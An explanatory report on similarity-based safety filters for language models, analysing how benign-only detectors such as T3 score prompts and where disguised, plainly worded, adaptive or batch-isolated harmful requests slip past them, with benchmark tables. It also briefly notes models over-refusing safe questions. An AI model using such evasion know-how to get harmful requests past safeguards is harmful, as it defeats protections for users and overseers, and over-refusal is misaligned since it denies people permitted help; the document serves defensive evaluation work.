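# How well similarity-based content filters withstand reworded and disguised harmful requests

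## What is a similarity-based filter, and what counts as an attack on it?

A similarity-based filter is a safeguard for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It turns each request into a list of numbers, measures how far that list lies from the lists of stored examples, and blocks or admits the request accordingly. Developers add such filters because a model's own training to decline harmful requests is unreliable. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, gave fifteen open models 1,712 harmful requests in reworded or disguised form, and the median model refused about a third of them. (They counted stock refusal phrases, which misses some refusals in other words, so the true figure is probably higher.)

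A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe the attack in two steps in *SoK*, a survey of filters against jailbreaks. Someone writes a prompt, and a judge then checks whether the model's answer serves the harmful aim. When there is a filter, the attacker has to get the prompt past it and still get a harmful answer from the model. The share of attacks that pass the filter is therefore a different measure from the share that end in a harmful answer. For example, a prompt garbled enough to pass the filter may also be too garbled for the model to answer usefully.

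### Where the filter sits

A filter can check the request before the model receives it, the model's internal computations, or the finished answer. Filtering the request first uses the least compute, since the model never processes a blocked prompt. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) filters requests this way. An output filter can examine what the model actually wrote, but it has to wait for the text.

Filters that read the model's hidden layers fall in between. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) takes 4,096 numbers from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and feeds them to a classifier that runs alongside the model. *TrajGuard* (2026) keeps reading hidden layers while the model generates its answer. The drawback, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that the filter needs access to the model's internals. The company that runs the model has this access, and so does anyone who downloads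 an open model, but a customer who uses the model over the internet does not.

*Reflex-Guard* and *Safety Beyond the Interface* both use trained classifiers, which learn a boundary between harmful and benign prompts rather than measuring distance to stored examples. A similarity-based filter could be used in the same places, because it needs only a vector to compare with its stored examples.

### Embeddings

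That vector is the embedding, the fixed-length list of numbers by which a model represents a text. It usually comes from a text encoder, a separate and fairly small model that only produces embeddings. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) defines an encoder as a function φ from sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) to vectors of d real numbers. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors, cos(φ(s₁), φ(s₂)), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every vector has length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them equals 2(1 − cosine), so a filter ranks neighbours the same way whether it uses distance or cosine.

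Nearby vectors tend to mean similar text because developers train encoders to make it so. As *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) explains, training pulls together pairs of similar texts, such as a question and its answer, and pushes apart pairs that have nothing to do with each other. One common encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, learned from more than a billion pairs. For a text s, a similar text s⁺ and an unrelated text s⁻, the training penalty is

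−log [ exp(cos(s, s⁺)) / (exp(cos(s, s⁺)) + exp(cos(s, s⁻))) ],

where cos(s, s⁺) stands for the cosine between the two embeddings. The penalty shrinks as s⁺ moves closer and s⁻ moves away.

This produces a tendency with known gaps. *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026), a paper on sorting sentences by topic, relies on the link between cosine and meaning for general English but treats it as less certain for specialised text and for languages with little training data. Negation is a gap even in plain English, which *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes to a notion of similarity based mainly on topic. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences saying that grant funding "may be available" and "may very well be available" had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one raised the cosine to 0.98. This matters for a safety filter because a question about preventing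 a poisoning and a question about committing one share most of their topic.

A filter can also take its embedding from the language model it protects. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes a vector for every token, and the vector at the last token draws on everything before it. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) argues that these internal vectors carry stronger signals of harm than general-purpose embeddings do, and takes them from a middle layer before the model produces any answer. Mishra and colleagues found less of an advantage. When they trained the same simple classifier on the same examples, vectors from the end of the user's request did about as well overall as ordinary encoder embeddings. Vectors from just before the reply detected more, but largely because they reflected whether the model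 was about to refuse, so a filter built on them is weakest on the harmful prompts that the model would not refuse, where it is most needed.

### Three choices of reference set

The stored examples make up the filter's reference set, and designs differ most in what that set contains. The most direct design stores known harmful prompts and blocks whatever resembles them. Wang and colleagues place EEG-Defender and JBShield in this group because both compare the model's internal features for a new prompt with those for jailbreak prompts. Such a filter may miss an attack that resembles nothing in its reference set.

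A benign-only filter stores acceptable requests and blocks any request that is too different from them. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a filter of this kind, T3, from about 40,000 prompts in three public collections of everyday instructions, using three text encoders. With this approach, defenders don't have to list harms or keep extending a catalogue of attacks, which an attacker could evade with a single form it lacks. The approach depends on harmful prompts looking different from normal ones.

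Ganguly and colleagues say that jailbreaks must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. A benign-only filter depends heavily on that premise because it measures a request's distance from benign examples, not its harmfulness. It therefore catches a harmful request only to the extent that the request is also unusual.

The remaining design stores examples of both classes and measures which class a request is closer to. The simplest version uses a contrastive score, the distance from benign examples minus the distance from harmful ones. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* adopts this score, arguing that benign-only filters confuse malicious intent with unfamiliarity. Latent Guard, the main filter that Mishra and colleagues tested, also uses this design, comparing a prompt's hidden-layer vectors with the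 average harmful and the average harmless vector. This design again requires a list of harms, though the list need not be complete to be useful.

### Natural shift, adversarial shift and hard inputs

A request is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the reference set. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes changes of background, such as a move from film reviews to book reviews, from changes of substance, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. Both are natural shift, a change in the requests that nobody made to defeat the filter. New users who speak a different language or work in a different profession would also cause natural shift.

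Adversarial shift is a change made to harmful requests so that they pass the filter. When the filter is benign-only, a successful attacker makes harmful requests more similar to its reference set of harmless ones. Natural shift instead makes harmless requests less similar to that set, so the filter blocks them by mistake.

Jailbreaks do not always help a request get past a similarity-based filter. The people who write them usually target the model and may not know about the filter. Some jailbreaks append gibberish found by automatic search, and Wang and colleagues note that early filters caught these simply because the text was unreadable. Others split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or replace revealing words with bland ones, which may well make the prompt more similar to ordinary ones.

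The inputs that cause trouble for these filters fall into three groups, which published test sets often mix. The first is the plainly worded harmful request, where the user asks directly without trying to evade the filter. Such a request can still get past a benign-only filter if it reads like any other short question.

A disguised harmful request has the same aim as a plain one but is worded or presented differently. Of the 1,712 disguised harmful prompts of Mishra and colleagues, 662 use slang, dialect, misspellings, technical terms or a different sentence form, 750 include an argument that the request is legitimate, and 300 use tactics taken from real jailbreaks. Those tactics come from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which built its own test prompts by combining a plain harmful request with one to five tactics.

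The opposite case is a harmless request that looks odd or alarming. *XSTest* (2023), a test of excessive caution, includes questions such as how to blow up a balloon. It found that several leading models of the time refused safe questions because of single words. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) distinguishes 18 types of such prompts, including those with double meanings, fictional crimes or the vocabulary of certain professions. A prompt's form can mislead as much as its vocabulary, so *WildTeaming at Scale* also includes 210 harmless prompts structured like jailbreaks.

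Form and intent are therefore separate properties of a request. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) trains a classifier on hidden layers to identify separately whether a prompt is direct or disguised and whether it is benign or harmful. A single distance from a benign reference set cannot represent both properties separately.

### Measuring a filter

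A filter gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose five benign requests score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and four harmful ones score 0.35, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. With the threshold at 0.50, the usual measures are as follows.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | share of harmful requests that the filter blocks | 3 of 4 | 75% |
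| False-alarm rate | share of benign requests that the filter blocks | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| AUROC | probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one | 17 of 20 pairs | 0.85 |
| FPR@95 | false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful requests | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold can raise the detection and false-alarm rates but never lower them. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one benign request in which the harmful request scores higher, with ties counted as half, and it equals 0.5 for a filter that scores requests at random. FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful requests. With only four harmful requests, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold has to drop below 0.35, and the filter also flags the benign requests at 0.40 and 0.70.

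AUROC can make a filter look better than it is because it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. *What Information Matters?* (2026) also warns that AUROC can be misleadingly high when the inputs to be caught are rare. Mishra and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing filters at the same false-alarm rate. They set each filter's threshold so that it flags exactly as many benign prompts as the model itself refuses, about one in twenty, and then count the harmful prompts it catches.

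FPR@95 depends on which class counts as positive. Ganguly and colleagues count harmful requests as positive, as in the table. Much of the literature on out-of-distribution detection developed around image classifiers. In that literature, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts familiar inputs as positive, which for a filter means benign requests. "FPR at 95% TPR" is then the share of harmful requests that get through when the filter admits 95% of benign ones. In the example, admitting all five benign requests puts the threshold at 0.70, and two of the four harmful requests pass, so FPR@95 is 50% instead of 40% for the same filter on the same data. AUROC is 0.85 under both conventions.

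Papers still differ on which class they call positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar inputs as positive, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) reports false alarms on them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) explains both conventions. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another's results while switching between the two without saying so. Comparing FPR@95 across papers therefore requires first checking which class each one calls positive.

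### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

All these figures also depend on who chose the harmful requests and when. In a fixed test, the prompts are written before the filter is built, or at least without regard to it. The rewording set of Mishra and colleagues is fixed in this sense, since they tuned no prompt against the filters under test. Latent Guard still did much worse on this set, with a median AUROC of 0.62, compared with at least 0.998 on requests like those it was built from.

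In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular filter, for instance by repeatedly rewriting a blocked request and keeping the changes that bring it closer to passing. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studied a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads for a user. It found that defences that let through few fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises researchers for reusing collections of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, because this makes a strong defence look easier to build than it is.

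An adaptive test can also mislead if the attacker never makes progress. In tests of *RAISED* (2026), another defence against prompt injection, an automated attacker scored zero on every attempt in most configurations, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as a success, because failing to find an attack is not evidence that none exists.

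## How does a filter trained only on benign requests decide what to block?

The idea of blocking harmful requests because they are unusual goes back at least to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The paper is mostly about how Anthropic trained a chat assistant on human preferences. In a short section near the end, the researchers tried to build a filter that would need less labelling than limiting the assistant to approved topics or blocking a list of known bad behaviour.

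Bai and colleagues' data had two parts. For the helpfulness part, paid workers asked the assistant for help with ordinary text tasks, such as answering questions or editing documents. For the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. The filter learned only from the helpfulness part. For each prompt, the researchers took the vector of activations at one layer of the language model and measured its distance from the vectors for the helpfulness prompts. They then checked whether unseen prompts from the harmlessness part were farther away.

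The filter usually separated harmful requests from benign ones, with an AUROC of about 0.85 using the best layer of the largest model (52 billion parameters). Larger models did better, and their middle layers did best. But a few harmful examples helped more than size did. When Bai and colleagues gave the filter ten harmful prompts, the largest model's AUROC rose to 0.94. A model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86 with ten such prompts, about the same as the 52-billion-parameter model without any.

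The researchers saw generality as the advantage of the benign-only version, because it can flag anything unlike a request for help, whatever the harm. They conceded that it was clearly worse at finding harmful prompts. The workers who wrote those prompts were trying to trick the assistant and had no reason to evade a filter, so the figures don't measure how well the filter catches prompts disguised to get past it. The harmful prompts and the requests for help probably also differ in topic and tone, and a filter can use those differences without detecting harm.

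### Scoring rules

A benign-only filter needs a rule that turns the embedding x of a new request into one number, using only the reference embeddings x₁, …, xₘ. The most direct rule is the k-nearest-neighbour distance,

s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference example. With k = 1, one strange example in the reference set makes everything around it look normal. A larger k requires several examples nearby. The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the benign data, so it works when benign requests form separate clusters, such as recipes and computer code. In exchange, the filter has to keep every reference embedding and search through them for each request.

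The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary. The filter computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

μ = (1/m) Σᵢ xᵢ,  C = (1/m) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

s(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Multiplying by the inverse of C makes a deviation count for more in directions where benign requests vary little. Suppose benign embeddings have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.05 and 8.94, because benign examples often have two high coordinates but almost never have one high and one low.

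Bai and colleagues leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking. They also subtract a second squared distance, computed from a matrix that keeps the variances in C but sets the correlations to zero. In the example, the first squared distance is 4.2 for one point and 80 for the other, and the second is 8 for both, so the scores are −3.8 and 72. With this subtraction, a request scores high mainly for breaking the usual correlations and much less for being far out along a familiar direction.

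On real text, the scaling can make a large difference. In a demonstration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.733 for straight-line distance from the mean and 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance. However, the rule assumes a single centre. If benign requests form two clusters, the mean may fall in the empty space between them, and a request there would get a very low score despite resembling neither cluster. Some detectors combine Mahalanobis distance with nearest-neighbour distance, as *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) does in a single score for detecting unfamiliar images.

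The one-class support vector machine, which dates from 2001, draws a boundary around most of the reference set. In its usual form the score is

s(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

and the filter blocks x when the score is above zero. Each exponential equals 1 when x coincides with reference example xᵢ and shrinks towards 0 as x moves away, at a speed set by γ. The sum is therefore a weighted count of nearby benign examples, and ρ is the count a request needs to pass. Training chooses the weights αᵢ, which add up to 1, and most of them end up at zero. Only examples on or outside the boundary keep a positive weight, so the filter can discard the rest. The developer also chooses a number ν between 0 and 1, which caps the share of reference examples that training may leave outside the boundary. With ν = 0.05, at most 5% of them fall outside.

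### Setting the threshold

The support vector machine comes with its own cut-off, but the developer has to choose one for each of the two distances. Without harmful examples, developers usually fix the false-alarm rate. They score some benign requests that are not in the reference set and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. DataEval, a software library with a nearest-neighbour detector, does much the same with the reference examples themselves and by default treats 95% of them as normal. A detector that does this has to ignore each example's distance to itself, which is zero, or the threshold will be too low.

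This procedure controls how often the filter blocks benign requests, but leaves unknown how often it admits harmful ones. If future benign requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold, the filter will block about 5% of them, or 50,000 a day for a service that receives a million benign requests daily. The developer could aim for 0.1% instead, but would need many more benign examples to estimate the threshold, since only one in a thousand would lie beyond it. The higher threshold would also admit more harmful requests, and the developer cannot estimate how many from benign data alone.

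Ganguly and colleagues emphasise FPR@95 for T3. The threshold for this measure comes from the harmful prompts in each test set, so an operator with only benign data could not find it. FPR@95 shows how well the scores separate benign from harmful prompts, but the false-alarm rate in use could be quite different.

### A worked example

Encoders often scale every embedding to length 1, so embeddings with two coordinates would all lie on a circle. The straight-line distance between two points on that circle is 2 sin(angle/2), where the angle is the one between them. Suppose the reference set has five benign requests at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and the filter uses the distance to the second-nearest one (k = 2).

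The filter sets its threshold by scoring each benign example against the other four. The examples at 10, 20 and 30 degrees each have two neighbours 10 degrees away, so they score 2 sin(5°) = 0.174. The two end examples have their second-nearest neighbour 20 degrees away, so they score 2 sin(10°) = 0.347. A threshold of 0.35 is just high enough to admit all five.

Three new requests arrive: a plainly worded harmful request at 90 degrees, the same request in disguise at 25 degrees, and a harmless request on an unfamiliar subject at −60 degrees. The table also gives their Mahalanobis distances from the same five examples.

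| Request | Angle | Distance to second neighbour | Mahalanobis distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring benign example | 0° or 40° | 0.347 | 1.85 | admit |
| Plain harmful request | 90° | 1.00 | 25.2 | block |
| Disguised harmful request | 25° | 0.087 | 1.11 | admit |
| Harmless, unfamiliar request | −60° | 1.147 | 31.9 | block |

The plain request is 50 degrees from its nearest neighbour and 60 degrees from the second, and the 60-degree angle gives it a score of 2 sin(30°) = 1.00. The disguised request is 5 degrees from two benign examples and scores lower than any benign example. The unfamiliar request scores highest.

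No other threshold would solve the problem. The threshold would have to fall below 0.087 to catch the disguised request, and the filter would then block all five benign examples if it scored them the same way. Admitting the unfamiliar request would require a threshold of at least 1.147, which would also let the plain harmful request through. Switching to the Mahalanobis distance doesn't help either, since it puts the three requests in the same order. The positions in this example are made up, so experiments are needed to show how often real disguises place a harmful request among benign ones.

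### How T3 scores a prompt

T3, from February 2026, uses distances between neighbours less directly. *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to detect unfamiliar and computer-generated images, and T3 applies it to text with different encoders.

T3 first embeds each prompt with three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales each embedding to length 1. Encoders differ in which texts they place close together, so a prompt that is close to benign prompts under one encoder may be far from them under another.

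For each encoder, T3 then draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. The balls are smaller where benign prompts are denser, and together they outline the region that benign prompts occupy. T3 also draws a ball around every test prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. It uses the two sets of balls to compute four statistics for each test prompt, where m is the number of reference prompts.

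| Statistic | Value for a test prompt | Balls used |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies in any reference ball, otherwise 0 | around reference prompts |
| Density | number of reference balls containing the prompt, divided by km | around reference prompts |
| Recall | share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's ball | around test prompts |
| Coverage | 1 if at least one reference prompt lies inside the test prompt's ball, otherwise 0 | around test prompts |

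In the circle example, the disguised request at 25 degrees lies inside the balls around the benign examples at 20, 30 and 40 degrees. Its precision is 1 and its density is 3/(2 × 5) = 0.3. Ganguly and colleagues prove that prompts from the same distribution as the reference set have an average density of 1/m, which is 0.2 here, so by this measure the disguised request is more typical than an average benign one. The requests at 90 and −60 degrees lie outside all the balls, so their precision and density are both 0.

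T3 computes twelve numbers per prompt, four statistics from each of three encoders. To model these numbers for harmless prompts, it splits its benign examples at random into two halves so that, as in Forte, one half can serve as the reference set and the other can stand in for test prompts. It then fits a density model to the resulting lists of twelve numbers. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, a sum of up to 64 bell-shaped clusters, and chooses the number of clusters by a standard statistical criterion. The other uses a one-class support vector machine. A new prompt scores high when its twelve numbers are rare among benign prompts, and T3 rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

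What the filter blocks depends on the contents of its benign examples. The main text of the T3 paper lists three sources, Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, but its appendix adds a fourth, hh-rlhf, which is based on data that Bai and colleagues collected. The T3 paper also notes that even the preferred replies in hh-rlhf contain lists of profanities. If text like that enters the reference set, the filter learns to treat it as typical.

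Ganguly and colleagues also prove that the statistics change when harmful prompts come from a different distribution than benign ones. If a share α of harmful prompts fall where benign prompts never do, average precision tends to 1 − α as the reference set grows. If harmful prompts occupy the same region as benign ones but in different proportions, average coverage is lower than it is for benign prompts.

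These results concern averages over many prompts, but a filter has to classify each prompt separately. Suppose the reference and test sets are equally large and k = 5. By the paper's formula, average coverage for benign prompts is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 0.993. If half the harmful prompts fall where benign prompts are half as common as harmful ones, and the other half fall where benign prompts are 1.5 times as common, average coverage for harmful prompts drops to 0.959. With enough prompts, the difference between the two groups would be detectable. But about 96% of the harmful prompts would still have a coverage of 1, as would nearly all benign prompts.

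### Scores that depend on the batch

Recall and coverage use balls drawn among the test prompts, so a prompt's score depends on the other prompts in its batch. For example, with k = 2 and the same five reference examples, the earlier plain harmful request at 90 degrees could score differently in two different batches of five.

| The other four prompts in the batch | Radius of the ball at 90° | Reference examples inside | Recall | Coverage |
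|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests at 5°, 15°, 25°, 35° | 1.07 | those at 30° and 40° | 0.4 | 1 |
| Similar attacks at 85°, 95°, 100°, 105° | 0.09 | none | 0 | 0 |

When the request is tested alongside other attacks, its neighbours are close, so its ball is tiny and contains no benign examples. In a batch of ordinary requests, its nearest neighbours are far away, and its ball is large enough to contain two benign examples. The average recall for a benign prompt is k/n, where n is the number of test prompts, and here that is 2/5 = 0.4. A lone attack in an ordinary batch therefore looks normal by recall and coverage. Precision and density don't depend on the batch and are 0 in both cases, so T3 could still block the attack, but based on only two of the four measures.

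The reverse can happen to harmless requests. A benign prompt at 20 degrees, placed with the four attacks, has its second-nearest test neighbour 75 degrees away. A ball of that radius around the prompt contains all five reference examples, so its recall is 1.0, compared with an average of 0.4. The density model may well score that as unusual too.

In the Forte paper, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge the dependence, writing that recall and coverage turn the method into a two-sample test, which compares one group of inputs with another. They don't expect this to cause trouble in practice, because an operator normally tests a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their poster for T3 also describes testing on a mixture. However, the circle example shows that the proportions of the mixture matter, and an operator doesn't know them in advance.

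An appendix to the Forte paper defines the radius of the test input's ball as the distance to its k-th nearest *reference* example, instead of deriving it from the other test prompts. That would remove the dependence on the batch, but it would also make recall and coverage useless. The ball would always hold exactly k reference examples, so recall would be k/m and coverage would be 1 for every input.

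T3 relies heavily on that information. When Ganguly and colleagues used only precision and density, FPR@95 on four test sets was between 21% and 35%. With only recall and coverage it was at most 4%, and with all four statistics at most 2%, so most of the improvement comes from recall and coverage, which depend on the batch. Their toxicity tests drew up to 10,000 harmful texts from a single source, such as offensive posts on social media. If T3 scores many of these together, they will often be one another's nearest neighbours, as in the second row of the table. One attack among thousands of ordinary requests is closer to the first row. The experiment didn't vary the share of attacks in the batch, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain in that case.

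Batch size also matters. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once, where it checks answers in groups of 32 as the model writes them. They fitted T3 for this test to 1,000 benign examples, 500 in each half. If k were 5, the average benign recall would be 5/500 = 0.01 during fitting but 5/32, or about 0.16, in a group of 32, if the group alone serves as the test set. Harmless text would then look unusual unless the operator refitted the density model for the smaller batch. Neither statistic can be computed for a request that arrives alone, because both need other test prompts. The operator could fill the batch with stored benign prompts, which would make the scores repeatable, but every attack would then be the only one in its batch, like the lone attack described above.

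### The typical-set argument

T3's name comes from the idea of a typical set in information theory. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most likely single sequence is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly every attempt produces around 90 heads. Each sequence of that kind is far less likely than all heads, but there are so many of them that together they hold almost all of the probability. These sequences form the typical set. The all-heads sequence falls outside it, even though no other single sequence is more likely.

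This is why the researchers don't simply block improbable inputs. The Forte paper describes a model that had learned the probabilities of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers. Using low probability to flag the house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.065, far worse than guessing. A test of typicality on the same images reached 0.87.

If a vector has d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its length is nearly always close to √d when d is large. For d = 1,024, √d is 32, and about 90% of vectors have lengths between 30.8 and 33.2. The vectors form a thin shell around the mean, with almost none near the mean itself. Ganguly and colleagues measured the embeddings of 10,000 benign prompts from Alpaca and found that their distances from the mean followed this pattern closely.

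The argument for T3 is that benign requests, however varied they look, concentrate in a typical region, while attacks have to depart from natural language and so fall outside it. On this view, a filter can catch attacks by learning only where that region is.

The measurements support the first step. But harmful requests could be in the shell too, because points in many other directions are at the same distance from the mean. That is a good reason for T3 to examine a prompt's immediate neighbours as well as its distance from the mean, but doing so helps only if harmful requests have different neighbours from benign ones.

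The second step is much weaker. It fits gibberish attacks, but not a harmful question in plain words or a fluent request with an innocent cover story. Different people write the attacks and the reference set, so in one sense Ganguly and colleagues are right to call adversarial prompts out-of-distribution "by definition". But the filter measures distance in an encoder's space, and attacks need not lie far from benign prompts there. Elsewhere the paper says only that attacks are "often" atypical in that space, and its own comparisons include a clear exception. On AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, so the harmful requests usually looked more typical than the benign ones.

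T3 did far better on the same set, and Ganguly and colleagues also report that it caught most of a small set of attacks disguised as study questions. So whether the premise holds can depend on how typicality is measured. In their discussion, they replace the premise with a condition: filters of this kind work when safe and harmful content occupy separate regions, and fail when the regions overlap.

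## Which harmful requests do benign-only filters catch, and which do they miss?

In its published tests, T3 caught most abusive posts and comments but did much worse on plainly worded harmful questions. Ganguly and colleagues fitted it to about 40,000 benign prompts, then compared its scores for harmful texts with its scores for other benign prompts from the same collections. The harmful texts came from twelve public test sets, with at most 10,000 from each. Six of the sets contain abusive language, and the other six contain requests to a language model. Most of these requests are direct, although Ganguly and colleagues present the six sets as tests of adversarial and jailbreaking attacks.

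The table gives AUROC for both versions of T3 and for two plain distances from the paper's appendix. The last column gives the FPR@95 reported for the support vector version.

| Test set | Harmful texts | T3, support vector | T3, mixture | k-nearest-neighbour | Mahalanobis | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | offensive tweets | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | hateful and insulting tweets | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 3.5% |
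| HatEval | tweets attacking immigrants and women | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 4.1% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | beginnings of toxic sentences from the web | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 16.7% |
| Civil Comments | comments on news sites | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 17.2% |
| HASOC | offensive social media posts | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 18.6% |
| AdvBench | direct harmful commands | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 17.3% |
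| JailbreakBench | harmful requests | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | short harmful questions | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | harmful questions | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | harmful questions that resemble safe ones | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 87.6% |

The support vector version scored at least 0.96 on all six sets of abusive language. On the sets of requests, its scores ranged from 0.96 down to 0.58, only a little better than guessing. The mixture version did better on the three sets at the bottom of the table but worse on JailbreakBench and HarmBench, so neither is safer for an operator who doesn't know which requests to expect.

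Filters trained on harmful examples did better where T3 was weakest. DuoGuard, a small trained classifier, scored 0.85 on BeaverTails and 0.84 on XSTest. On four of the six sets of requests, all but AdvBench and JailbreakBench, at least one trained filter had a higher AUROC than either version of T3.

T3's lead on abusive language is also smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction compares T3's FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for the best alternative, and its 3.5% on Davidson with 61.7%. The higher figures are DuoGuard's, but Perspective, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity, did better than DuoGuard in the same experiments, with 51.7% and 10.7%. T3's advantage on Davidson is therefore about threefold, not eighteenfold. On Civil Comments, Perspective did slightly better than T3 on both measures.

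### What the FPR@95 figures count

The paper defines FPR@95 as a false-alarm rate, but the printed figures don't fit this definition. One test used 250 benign prompts and 46 harmful ones, so any false-alarm rate would be a multiple of 0.4%. T3's figure was 4.35%, which is not a multiple of 0.4% but matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts. In another test, with 1,500 benign prompts and 600 harmful ones, T3's figure was 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of benign ones.

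The figures therefore seem to follow the convention of the image literature and give the share of harmful prompts that pass when the filter admits 95% of benign ones. If so, T3's large reductions in "false positives" are reductions in missed harmful texts, with false alarms fixed at about 5% for every filter. An operator would find this miss rate more useful, because they can set the threshold using only benign prompts.

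On this reading, subtracting the figure from 100% gives the share of harmful texts caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The support vector version caught 98% of the harmful texts in OffensEval and 83% of those in AdvBench, but only 32% of those in MaliciousInstruct and 12% of those in BeaverTails and XSTest.

Either convention heavily penalizes a filter that gives only a few distinct scores. Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier from Meta, labels each prompt safe or unsafe, and the researchers converted the labels to fixed scores such as 0.9 and 0.1. If such a filter labels 6% of benign prompts unsafe, the only threshold that admits at least 95% of them admits every prompt, harmful ones included. That probably explains why one version of Llama Guard has an FPR@95 of 100% on all twelve sets. When the researchers used the probabilities behind its labels instead, its FPR@95 on HarmBench fell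 to 36%, well below T3's 58.5%.

### When harmful requests look more typical than benign ones

The two plain distances are the simplest benign-only filters. On most sets of requests, their AUROC was below 0.5, so they usually ranked a harmful request as more normal than a benign one. Ganguly and colleagues found the same with CIDER, a detector from the image literature that they adapted to measure the cosine distance from a prompt to its nearest benign examples. CIDER had an AUROC of 0.26 on MaliciousInstruct, so when a harmful request was paired with a new benign prompt, the harmful request was closer to the benign examples in 74% of pairs.

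The likely reason is that nearest-neighbour distance depends on how crowded a region is. Collections of everyday instructions contain many short general questions, which have plenty of close neighbours. They also contain long, specific tasks, such as summarising a given passage, which have few. Suppose 30% of new benign prompts are short questions at a distance of 0.3 from their neighbours, and the other 70% are specific tasks at a distance of 0.5. Short harmful questions at a distance of 0.4 would then score higher than the benign questions but lower than the specific tasks, giving an AUROC of 0.30. The filter would detect a real difference between harmful and harmless questions, but that difference would be smaller than the one between the two kinds of benign prompt.

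No threshold is useful in that situation. At a 5% false-alarm rate, CIDER seems to have caught none of the requests in MaliciousInstruct or AdvBench. Reversing the score would raise CIDER's AUROC on MaliciousInstruct to 0.74, but the reversed filter would block the most ordinary requests first. It would also fail on abusive language, with its AUROC on HASOC falling from 0.79 to 0.21.

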